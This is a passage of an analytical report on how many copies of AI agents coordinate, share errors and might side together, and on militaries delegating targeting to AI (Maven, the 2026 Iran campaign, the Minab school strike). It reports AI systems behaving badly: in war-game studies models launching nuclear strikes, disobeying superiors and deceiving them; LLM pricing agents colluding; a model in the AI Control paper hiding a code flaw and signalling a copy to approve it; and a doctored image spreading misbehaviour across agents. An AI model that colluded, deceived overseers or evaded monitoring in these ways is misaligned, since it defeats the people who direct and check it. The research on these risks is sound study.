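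The 440 years measure effort, much of which may have been duplicated or wasted. OpenAI has not shown how far the same model would have got with 100 agents, so it is unclear how much the other 9,900 added. The agents may also have had a head start. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI took up the proof after learning of a method that he and Levent Alpöge were using on a related problem, and OpenAI denies this.

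The result did have one feature that suits large numbers of agents. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. When a check like this exists, nearly all the attempts can fail as long as one succeeds. If each attempt has a chance p of success, and the attempts are independent, then:

chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

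If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, 100 attempts will produce at least one success about 10 per cent of the time, and 10,000 attempts will do so almost every time. Without a way to check the answers, somebody would have to find about ten right ones among 10,000.

In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown and colleagues measured how much repeated attempts help when answers can be checked automatically and when they can't. On a test of fixing bugs in real software, where automatic tests can check each fix, a model solved 15.9 per cent of problems with one attempt and 56 per cent with 250. On mathematical word problems, small models given 10,000 attempts produced at least one right answer for more than 95 per cent of problems. But methods of picking out the right answer without an answer key, such as taking the most common one, stopped improving after a few hundred attempts.

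Scale should therefore help AI most where success is easy to recognise. Hacking is one such field, because an attack either gets into the system or fails. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Generating 10,000 plans for winning a war is much less useful, because nobody can fight the war repeatedly to find the plan that works.

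### Why copies might work together better than people

Copies of a model start with the same knowledge and can start with the same instructions and files. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, expects this to make AIs that do research much easier to coordinate than human researchers. The AIs can give each other code and complete records of experiments, and they presumably won't be tempted to leave and start a rival company.

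Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, thinks that digital minds have a deeper advantage. In 2023 he told the BBC that it was as if 10,000 people all knew something as soon as one of them had learned it. His argument depends on the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The method has four steps:

1. Every copy starts with identical weights.
2. Each copy studies different material and works out how its weights should change.
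3. A computer averages these changes.
4. Every copy makes the average change, and so gains from material it never saw.

Copies of an AI model can share what they learn by exchanging weights, because a given weight does the same job in every copy. No two brains have the same connections, so people cannot share knowledge this way and have to put it into words. A model with a trillion one-byte weights contains 8 trillion bits, which would take about 6,500 years to read out at the 39 bits a second of human speech. This comparison exaggerates the advantage, since most of those bits would hold nothing new to another copy, but even a small fraction of them would take a person years to say.

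Developers already train models this way, and the copies need not be in the same building. In *DiLoCo* (2023), Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a language model on eight separate groups of chips. The model performed as well as one trained with constant communication, although the groups exchanged 500 times less data.

The copies that customers use generally do not pool their learning like this, because developers fix the weights before release. An agent that discovers how a client's accounting system works can save a note for other agents, but this does not change its weights. The developer may use records of the work to train a later model, unless it has promised the client not to. Hinton's argument will apply much more strongly if models start to learn continuously as they work. It applies least to systems from rival companies, because their weights differ in number and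 arrangement and so cannot simply be averaged.

### What happens when researchers add agents

Agents that share everything can still interfere with each other's work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Yubin Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team. It tested 180 combinations of model, task and team, with the same tools and token budget for single agents and teams.

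Teams did best on financial analysis, where one agent can study revenue while another studies costs. A team with a coordinator scored 81 per cent higher than a single agent. On a planning task based on the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, every kind of team scored 39 to 70 per cent lower than a single agent. On web search, agents that talked directly to each other scored 9 per cent higher than a single agent. Adding agents helped little or did harm once a single agent could do more than about 45 per cent of the tasks.

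Much of the teams' work went into coordination. Depending on how the researchers organised them, teams needed between 58 and 515 per cent more work than one agent, and doubling the number of agents roughly tripled the number of steps they took. Agents that worked separately and then combined their answers also multiplied errors about 17-fold compared with a single agent, while a coordinator that checked the agents' work kept this to about fourfold.

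A fixed budget allows a fair test of efficiency, but it leaves out the main attraction of scale, which is that an owner can spend more. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a system in which a lead agent sends other agents to search for different information. The system beat a single agent by 90 per cent on the company's own research test, but used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. Early versions started 50 agents for simple questions, and the agents distracted each other with constant updates.

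*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) identifies 14 kinds of failure in teams of AI agents. Roughly a third of the recorded failures arose between agents, and the rest came from poor instructions and design or from inadequate checking. In one case, an agent in charge of a phone knew that a login required a phone number as the username but did not tell its supervising agent, which kept trying the wrong username. The two could exchange information instantly, but this did not help because neither recognised what the other needed to know.

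Larger teams of AI agents in 2026 had some of the same problems as human organisations. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, the software company Cursor reported that 20 agents of equal rank got through only as much work as two or three when they shared a list of tasks and locked whatever they were working on, because they spent most of their time waiting. Without locks, they avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. Cursor then made some agents planners and others workers, after which hundreds of them worked for about a week on a web browser and wrote more than a million lines of code. Outside programmers complained that the first published version would not compile, so the number of lines is weak evidence of the browser's quality.

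Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 AI agents write a compiler, a program that turns human-written code into instructions a computer can run. The agents made good progress while each could work on a different failed test. But when they tried to compile Linux, an operating system, all 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's work. Carlini solved this by having an existing compiler compile most of Linux and giving the new compiler a random selection of files, so that each agent found different bugs. The finished compiler could build Linux and cost about $20,000 to produce.

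Carlini's method is an example of what Trammell calls parallelization technology, which is anything that lets more researchers work usefully at the same time. Trammell argues that progress is limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the means of dividing and combining their work. A robot factory could not double its productivity in ten minutes however many engineers it hired, because they would need several rounds of building and testing. Better tools can raise the limit, but developing them is also research and takes time.

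Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem and recording when extra agents start to duplicate each other's work. Kim and colleagues ran a similar test on small teams of 2025 models. The best evidence on teams of thousands of today's agents comes from single successes like the Navier–Stokes run, which show that large teams can work but not how much each agent adds.

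### Copies that make the same mistakes

A million copies of one model provide fewer than a million independent judgements, because they can make the same mistakes. If 101 reviewers are each right 70 per cent of the time, their majority is right more than 99.9 per cent of the time when their mistakes are independent, but only 70 per cent of the time when they all make the same mistakes. Real copies fall between these two cases, because models generate text partly at random and an owner can give each copy different instructions.

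Trammell considers the lack of variety among copies of an AI model a severe limitation for now. Even if every copy of Claude Fable 5 were as clever as Einstein, he writes, a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than Einstein and Niels Bohr, who disagreed about it. He expects developers eventually to make AI teams more varied than human ones, because they can adjust a model far more easily than a brain.

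Buying models from several companies protects against shared errors less than it might seem. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, two models gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time when both were wrong. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

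Shared faults could weaken AI in a conflict with people, because a trick that fools one copy may also fool the others. They could also make accidents much larger. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals, because they all ran the same software. Agents that exchange information can also spread a fault to each other. In *Agent Smith* (2024), Gu and colleagues simulated up to a million agents that chatted in pairs and remembered images. Giving a single agent one doctored image made almost all of them misbehave within a few dozen rounds, because each affected agent passed the image on.

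Untrustworthiness is harder to deal with when all copies of a model share it. A firm can dismiss a dishonest accountant and keep the others, but if one copy would steal given the chance, the rest probably would too. Having another copy audit the first may not help. *AI Control* (2023), by Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues, considers a model that hides a flaw in its code and relies on a second copy to approve it. The copies would not need to communicate beforehand, because each could work out which signal the other would use. The paper's remedies include having a weaker but more trusted model rewrite the code to remove possible signals.

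### Whether rival systems would side with each other

Companies and governments that compete with each other will own different AI systems. If one company's systems tried to seize power, others could help stop them, so the total number of AI systems would be a poor guide to the danger. Even copies of the same model can be opponents. AlphaZero became strong at chess by playing against itself, and two law firms can use the same model on opposite sides of a lawsuit.

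Karnofsky calls this balance-of-power objection a reasonable response to many stories about AI, but thinks it fails if AI systems collectively have different goals from people and are willing to coordinate against them. In that case, he writes, the important comparison is between the total number and resources of AI systems and those of people. He expects such systems to behave well most of the time and wait for a good opportunity, as rebels often do before a civil war.

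The reply is correct if AI systems act together, but it assumes that they would, which is the point in dispute. Karnofsky says he is imagining systems that coordinate to overthrow humanity and leaving aside why they would. If half the world's AI systems remained loyal to people, they would count on the human side, and the comparison would be very different.

Whether copies of a model would unite depends on their goals. If training gave the model a lasting goal about the world, such as filling it with as many computers as possible, every copy would share that goal and have reason to help the others, whoever owned them. If each copy mainly aims to succeed at the task its user has set, copies with rival users have opposing goals. Today's models mostly behave as if they are focused on their assigned tasks, though Carlsmith and others worry that training could also produce lasting goals about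 the world. Systems from different developers would have less in common and would need to find out whether they could trust each other, because a system that proposed a rebellion to a stranger would risk being reported.

Rival systems can cooperate against people without any such plan. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put agents based on GPT-4 in charge of prices at competing firms. They told each agent to earn long-run profits for its own firm and did not mention collusion, yet the agents settled on prices above the competitive level. Assad and colleagues found a similar pattern with simpler software in a real market. In German towns with two or three competing petrol stations, profit margins rose only when all of the stations had adopted pricing algorithms. In both cases the owners gained at their customers' expense. These results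 are good evidence that AI systems can coordinate without an agreement, but weak evidence that they would do so against the people they work for.

A balance of power also requires several sides of comparable strength. About 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. If one American developer's model ran on most of that computing power, all other companies' and countries' systems combined might be too few to stop it.

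Weaker parties have survived by exploiting rivalry between stronger ones. In the first half of the eighteenth century, the Iroquois Confederacy kept much of its independence by playing Britain and France against each other in North America. It lost most of its bargaining power when Britain won in 1763. Competition between AI systems could protect people in a similar way, as long as no side wins and the rivals do not find that they would gain more by dividing human resources among themselves.

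## How military decisions pass from people to AI

Rivalry between states could also push them to give AI more say over the use of force. An army that decides sooner can hit a target before it moves or fires, and the easiest step to shorten is often a person's check of the decision.

### The race to decide first

John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and fighter pilot, described combat as a repeated cycle in which each side observes what is happening, orients itself by working out what it means, decides what to do, and acts. He argued in briefings from the 1970s onwards that the side with the quicker cycle gains a growing advantage, because its opponent keeps reacting to a situation that has already changed. Pentagon planners use much the same sequence. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes an American strategy for linking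 forces in three stages, "sense", "make sense" and "act", with AI mainly in the second.

Suppose a mobile launcher fires a missile and drives off 15 minutes later. A drone takes two minutes to find it, analysts take five to identify it, a commander and a lawyer take ten to approve a strike, and the army's missile takes four to arrive. The total is 21 minutes, so the launcher escapes. If AI identifies the launcher in one minute, the total falls to 17, which is still too late. The army can't do much to shorten the missile's flight, so it has to approve strikes in under eight minutes or let such launchers go. Amdahl's law applies again here, because human approval does not speed up and so limits the gain from faster identification.

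Two rivals may have to choose at the same time whether to review their strikes fully or cut the review short. Suppose a side that is faster than its rival gains 3 points and the rival loses 3. But hasty review leads to mistakes that kill civilians or widen the war, so both sides lose 2 points for each side that cuts its review short.

| | B reviews fully | B cuts review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A reviews fully** | A 0, B 0 | A −5, B 1 |
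| **A cuts review** | A 1, B −5 | A −4, B −4 |

Whatever B does, A ends up one point better off by cutting its review, and the same goes for B. So both cut, neither becomes faster than the other, and each gets −4 when it could have had 0. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If v is the value of being faster and c is what a side's own hasty review costs it, then:

gain from cutting review = v − c

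The value of v varies widely between targets. A ship under missile attack has seconds to respond, and a launcher may move within minutes, so speed is worth a lot in both cases. For a building that has stood for years, v is close to zero, because planners can review it weeks before the war starts. The race is therefore a good reason for armies to cut reviews of time-sensitive targets, but not of fixed ones. Armies may also underestimate c, since much of the harm falls on civilians in another country.

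Boyd gave more weight to orientation than many of his followers do. A side that misreads the situation only makes its mistakes sooner by completing its decision cycle quickly.

### Steps from sorting data to attacking

Armies rarely hand over a whole decision at once. They usually start with a decision-support system, software that proposes options, such as targets, for a person to approve. An autonomous weapon goes much further. Once someone activates it, it selects and attacks targets without further human action.

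| Step | What the software does | What people still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sorting data | Labels vehicles and buildings in images | Check the labels and look for targets |
| Proposing targets | Lists and ranks possible targets | Choose from the list |
| Matching weapons | Suggests an aircraft, a munition and a route | Approve the strike |
| Supervised attack | Attacks unless someone intervenes | Watch, and stop it if there is time |
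| Unsupervised attack | Finds and attacks targets within set limits | Decide where and when to switch it on |

The Pentagon's Project Maven has moved through the first three steps in less than a decade. It began in 2017 as a way to scan drone video, because the military had far more footage than its analysts could watch. In February 2024 a senior official said that Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets of recent American air strikes. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, says this was the first such public statement about particular strikes.

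The current version, the Maven Smart System, comes from the data-analysis company Palantir. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, it combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield, and identifies which unit is best placed to strike a target. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* adds that a user can then order the strike and watch its effects in the same program. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) compares the system to a food delivery app that recommends what the customer is likely to want.

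Maven has also become harder to do without. The Pentagon's AI chief said in Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. Every American combatant command uses it, and the military now also uses it for logistics, supply chains and budgets.

In the first three steps, a human is in the loop, meaning a person must approve each action before it happens. Military writers describe the fourth step as having a human *on* the loop. *The Demise of Natural-Born Killers through Human-Machine Teamings Yet to Come* (Zweibelson, 2023) gives the example of a defence system that fires at incoming rockets immediately but waits for a person if it detects something as large as an aircraft. This works only if the system can tell the two apart. In 2003, American Patriot batteries in the Iraq war mistook a British Tornado and a US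 Navy fighter for missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen. A Pentagon review later found that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that its crews had been trained to trust the software.

Weapons can attack without supervision even if they lack advanced AI. Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from around 1990, circles over an area and dives onto radars that it detects by their signals. However, radars are unusually easy to recognise, and few are near anything that looks similar. Other targets are harder. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data that Bloomberg reported in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. Image recognition may well have improved since.

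Software can gain considerable influence before the last two steps. An officer who picks from a ranked list can reject a bad suggestion but does not see the options the software left out. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes a tool that would shorten this step further. The officer still decides only if he or she can tell good proposals from bad ones. If an officer approves 999 of 1,000 proposals, the proposals may be excellent or the officer may not be reading them. Only an independent check of a sample could show which.

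### The air campaign against Iran

The United States used Maven on its largest scale so far in Operation Epic Fury, the air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Anthropic's Claude through Maven to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. American forces also hit 1,000 targets in that time. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads the command, called the effort nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003 (Bloomberg Government, *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations*, 2026).

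Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) found that the United States and Israel hit more targets a day in the first days of the war than in any of their campaigns in recent decades, and about twice as many as Israel hit at the start of its war in Gaza. The American pace had fallen to 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks, according to figures from the think tank CSIS in Al-Monitor (2026). The campaign reached 13,000 strikes over 38 days, or about 340 a day.

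Accounts differ on what Claude did. Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site relaying The Washington Post, reports that Maven, working with Claude, suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. In Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon*, a source close to Anthropic says Claude did not draw up lists of targets. Albergotti describes Claude as scanning and summarising documents for Maven to use. The Pentagon has also credited xAI's Grok with helping to deliver 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets in 96 hours, according to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Says Elon Musk's Grok Helped Deliver 2,000 Iran Strikes*. The Pentagon made this claim in a sworn statement opposing a lawsuit over pollution from xAI's data centres, so it had a reason to stress Grok's importance. These accounts are compatible if Maven produced the lists and language models supplied some of the information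 behind them.

Pentagon users consumed 20 billion language-model tokens a day during the campaign, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. Epoch's figures for GPT-5 imply that a person's working day is equivalent to 0.8 to 8 million tokens, so this is the work of 2,500 to 25,000 people. The estimate would be lower if the 20 billion includes text that the models only read.

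How carefully people could check the targets depends on how many people were checking:

time per target = reviewers × hours each works ÷ targets

A single reviewer working for 24 hours without a break would have 86 seconds for each of 1,000 targets. Kane and Chaudhry cite the book *Project Maven* for the claim that the program has since raised the number to 5,000 in a day, which would leave 17 seconds each. More reviewers would have more time:

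| Reviewers | 1,000 targets a day | 5,000 targets a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, working 24 hours | 86 seconds | 17 seconds |
| 20, working 12 hours each | 14 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 200, working 12 hours each | 2 hours 24 minutes | 29 minutes |

The Pentagon does not appear to have said how many people reviewed targets in Iran. Tech Brew reports that AI apparently reduced the staff needed to identify targets from 2,000 analysts in the 2003 Iraq war to about 20. That comparison comes from a 2024 Georgetown University study of army exercises, not from a count of the people who worked on Iran. Hvylya, citing The Economist, quotes a retired colonel who led Maven's development at an army corps as saying that Maven could plan an operation on the scale of the Iraq war with a tenth of the manpower. A tenth of 2,000 would be 200 people, who would have ten times as long for each target as 20 people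 would.

The 86-second figure is therefore an illustration and probably doesn't describe the first day. Many of that day's targets would have come from lists that American analysts had compiled over decades and military lawyers had examined. Albergotti reports that people would have looked at them again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. The calculation matters more for later days, when a larger share of targets may have been new or moving.

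Time for review helps only if reviewers use it. MINT Lab's *AI in War and by the Military*, a literature review, relays a warning from Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that people who face too much data end up repeatedly clicking "accept". In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that officers in Gaza spent about 20 seconds on each person whom a system called Lavender had marked as a militant, mainly to check that the target was male. The officers reportedly knew that the system was wrong about one time in ten. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said that its analysts examined every target independently. If the report is accurate, a human formally remained in the loop, but officers left most of the judgement to the system.

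Iran had no comparable system, so fear of a faster opponent can't explain the American pace. According to Hvylya, one source told The Washington Post that Maven and Claude had turned "weeks-long battle planning into real-time operations", and that this had reduced Iran's ability to strike back. A side can want speed even when its opponent can't match it, so an agreement between equal rivals would remove only part of the pressure to move faster.

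### The strike on the Minab school

On the first day of the campaign, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 people killed, 123 of them children (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). Iranian state media reported 168 deaths. In May, Admiral Cooper conceded that the Pentagon's own inquiry had linked the strike to an American missile (Shalev, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, 2026).

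The school stood next to a Revolutionary Guard compound, and American records still listed the building as a military site. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times report, an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool, but the tool had no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years late.

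In March, Albergotti concluded from interviews with former officials that people were to blame for the strike on the school, and that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake. The school appeared in Iranian business listings, so a web search could have prevented the strike. Satellite images also showed new walls and a separate entrance.

Bloomberg later reported that AI had played a larger part, citing people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg's sources said that Maven took in the outdated record and included the school among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. Some Central Command staff placed too much confidence in those recommendations. Maven had also cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, and Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts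 and decisions about the team's role. Lawfare notes that the Pentagon had hired about 166 people for such work under President Biden.

The two accounts are compatible. People left a false entry in the database, Maven passed it on as a recommendation, and people approved it. Removing AI from the process would not have corrected the entry, and a longer review of the same records might have missed it too, since earlier reviewers had missed it several times. A check against a different source, such as a map or a business directory, would have been much more likely to catch it. The target did not require haste, because the building had been there for years.

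The inquiries have not settled who is responsible. The UN mission concluded that the school itself was the intended point of impact and found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The White House and the State Department rejected the report, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. Bloomberg did not report that software ordered or carried out the attack. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 23 October.

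Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). This may be sensible, because software can compare thousands of entries with public maps faster than any staff could. But after a mistake in which people trusted AI too much, the military responded by relying on AI for another step.

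### Drones and fighter aircraft

In Ukraine, radio jamming has pushed drones towards autonomy more than the desire for quick decisions has. A pilot steers an attack drone by video, and a jammer near the target can cut the link in the last few hundred metres. Manufacturers have responded with software that locks onto a target the pilot has chosen and completes the attack without the pilot. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, reported in 2025 that such guidance could raise the share of successful attacks from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. A person still selects the target, so these drones are not fully autonomous weapons.

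*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) reports that Ukraine uses models with millions of parameters, about a thousand times fewer than the smallest language models, and runs them on cheap computers that fit inside a drone. Limits on large data centres or advanced chips would therefore do little to stop militaries from delegating decisions to such models.

Letting drones choose their own targets is harder. The Ukrainian manufacturer Aero Center told Military Times that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged (*El mortal ataque a una escuela en Irán*). Aero Center and the other Ukrainian drone companies that spoke to the paper said they leave the final decision to strike to a person because the risk of hitting civilians is too high. Companies have an interest in saying so, but the low detection rate also gives them a practical reason to leave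 the decision to a person.

Russia may have gone further. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence service said Russia's V2U attack drone uses an Nvidia computer to search for and select targets by itself. If this is right, the V2U is an autonomous weapon. But Ukraine is at war with Russia, and it is easier to tell from wreckage what equipment a drone carried than how its operators used it.

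China is developing similar abilities but has no recent war to test them in. Gupta and Reddie describe a dataset of Chinese origin for training software to find the radars and missile launchers on American and allied destroyers. In January 2026 Chinese state television showed a system that it said let one soldier control more than 200 drones. One person can't direct 200 drones individually, so the software must make most of the choices about how they fly and divide the work. Chinese researchers have also built an "AI commander" that takes the top role in computer war games. They reported in 2024 that it was confined to the laboratory because Chinese military rules reserve command for people.

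Contests against human pilots give the clearest evidence that AI can outperform people in combat tasks. In the 2020 AlphaDogfight Trials, held by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, a program from Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights. The program had exact data on its opponent's position at all times, whereas in real combat a pilot or a program has to work out that position from imperfect sensors. The program also made head-on gun attacks that safety rules forbid in training.

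Drone racing removed that advantage. In 2023, Elia Kaufmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* that their drone Swift, which used only its own camera and motion sensors, won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology beat leading human pilots in a knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi. In both cases, the developers knew the course beforehand, and nobody tried to deceive or shoot at the drones.

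Tests with full-sized aircraft have been more cautious. In 2023 an AI system flew a modified F-16 in mock dogfights against a human pilot in another F-16, with safety pilots on board who did not need to take over. The US Air Force did not say who won. In 2025 the Swedish company Saab let an AI system from the German company Helsing fly a Gripen fighter in simulated long-range combat. The system manoeuvred the aircraft and signalled when the pilot should fire, but did not fire itself. If an air force found its AI consistently better at manoeuvring, it would have reason to take that task from the pilot first, because people react more slowly and cannot withstand such sharp turns. It could still have a person decide whom to shoot.

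### What models do in war games

Researchers have used war games to study how language models decide whether to start or widen a war. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues published the best-known early experiment in 2024. Eight copies of a model each led a fictional country for 14 turns. On each turn they chose from 27 kinds of action, including trade talks, cyberattacks, invasion and nuclear strikes, and another model described the consequences. Some games began peacefully, and others began with an invasion or a cyberattack.

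Fujimoto and Benz recount that all five models in the experiment, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, escalated at the start by a statistically significant amount. Violent actions were less common than peaceful ones, but most of the models occasionally made sudden, violent choices, including nuclear ones. A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training was the most extreme. All these models date from 2023 or earlier, so the results are now mostly of historical interest.

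Rongwu Xu and colleagues tested 12 newer models in 2025, including Claude 3.5 and OpenAI's reasoning model o1, in 14,400 simulations. They put each model in the role of an agent whose situation grew more desperate each turn, and recorded whether it took a catastrophic step such as a nuclear strike. Some models did so without being told to, and some went ahead after a superior had forbidden it or then deceived the superior about it. Better reasoning did not prevent this. The disobedience is more worrying for armies, which depend on subordinates obeying orders to hold fire.

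In February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London published an experiment with more capable models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do, and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind intended for the battlefield. All-out nuclear war was rare, but no model surrendered or chose to accommodate its opponent. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but became far more aggressive when it knew the game would end on a certain turn.

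These results show how models play a game, which may differ from how they would act in command. A model may treat the scenario as fiction, and nobody dies if it chooses badly. If the game rewards gaining territory and ends on a fixed turn, a leader who is behind on the last turn also loses nothing by taking risks. Human players also take risks in war games that they would avoid in life, so experiments without human players can't show that models are more warlike than people.

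In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave 214 national security experts and several language models the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. According to MINT Lab, the models resembled the experts overall but differed on important actions, and their choices changed with how the scenario was framed and whether the researchers simulated a discussion among the players. That sensitivity is a serious weakness in an adviser, because two officers who described the same crisis differently could get opposite recommendations.

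These tendencies matter even when a model only advises a commander. A model that drafts the commander's options can leave out waiting or make it sound unattractive. But a commander can ask for more options and consult other advisers, and none of the experiments by Rivera, Xu or Payne allowed for this. The experiments are good evidence that models can behave dangerously when they decide alone under pressure, but much weaker evidence about staffs that use models alongside human advice.

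### Rules and arms control

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack, although people often take it to require a human in the loop. An officer might meet the standard by deciding where to release a weapon and how long it may operate. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the directive exempts some defences that people supervise and lets the deputy secretary waive the review in urgent cases.

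The 2023 version was still in force in February 2026, when OpenAI cited it in describing its agreement with the Pentagon. It is department policy, not an act of Congress, so the Pentagon can change it on its own. It applies only to weapons, so it doesn't cover a system like Maven, which recommends targets to people.

More recent policy favours speed. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 requires the department to adopt the most advanced models within 30 days of their release. It also created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive rules on testing, contracts and hiring unless a statute requires them. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which President Trump signed on 5 June, likewise calls for new models within a month and for an end to "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also requires AI to be reliable and controllable, but Kane and Chaudhry object that it names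 no office to ensure this and directs no money to the work.

A month is a short time to find rare failures. Müller and colleagues' thousand failure-free tests could not rule out a rate of 3 failures in 1,000. At that rate, a model would fail on about 39 of 13,000 targets. Kane and Chaudhry support faster adoption but think hasty testing could defeat its purpose, because operators will avoid systems whose weaknesses nobody has identified. They also report that in May, after a dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon increased the number of AI suppliers on its most secret networks from one to eight without a matching increase in staff to evaluate the models. Despite this haste, the Pentagon missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects.

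Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September said human approval might not ensure control over decisions that AI helps to make, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). A rule could instead set a minimum review time for each kind of target, or require a check against a second source, which would have addressed the failure at Minab more directly.

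Government experts have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2017 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Their draft would ban autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war and require human judgement and control over the rest. Under their mandate, they had until the treaty's review conference in November 2026 to agree on the elements of a possible new instrument. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 164 to 6 to encourage this work, with the United States and Russia among the six opposed. The Geneva talks proceed by consensus, so either country can block an agreement there. Other countries could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as they did for landmines, but it would not bind the powers that did not join.

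Both players in the earlier game would be better off if they agreed to review strikes fully, provided each could check that the other complied. Such checks can take a lot of work, as nuclear arms control shows. Fujimoto and Benz describe two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that looked the same from outside, although a 1987 treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. No comparable measurement exists for AI. A drone that waits for a person's approval may be physically identical to one that does not, and its owner could change one into the other with a software update after the inspectors leave.

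Fujimoto and Benz want AI researchers to help develop ways of checking such agreements. They add that private companies lead AI development and that the technology changes faster than diplomats can negotiate. Because it may be too early for binding limits, they suggest starting with confidence-building measures, in which states share information about their military AI without agreeing to give anything up. For example, two states might explain which of their air defences can fire automatically, so that neither mistakes an automatic response for a decision to start a war.

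## Whether AI used by armies would control them

If treaties do not slow the spread of military AI, armies may leave most of their planning, targeting and flying to AI. The argument for catastrophe also depends on inferring that AI which performs these functions controls the army.

Human soldiers have sometimes taken power from the rulers they served. The sultans of medieval Egypt bought enslaved boys and trained them as elite soldiers, the Mamluks, partly because boys from abroad had no ties to local rivals. In 1250 the Mamluks killed the sultan, and they ruled Egypt until 1517. Modern armies could also overpower their own governments, yet in established democracies they almost never try. Soldiers did the army's work in both cases, but the Mamluks also had aims of their own, acted together and faced no equal force at home.

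### Four meanings of control

AI may control an army only by carrying out orders, as a missile's guidance computer does. It may shape the options commanders see, so that they choose among its proposals. It may become impossible to remove, because the army cannot fight without it or cannot switch it off. Or it may set the army's aims, deciding whom it fights and why. The argument for catastrophe depends on AI setting the aims, although the weaker kinds of control could lead to AI doing so.

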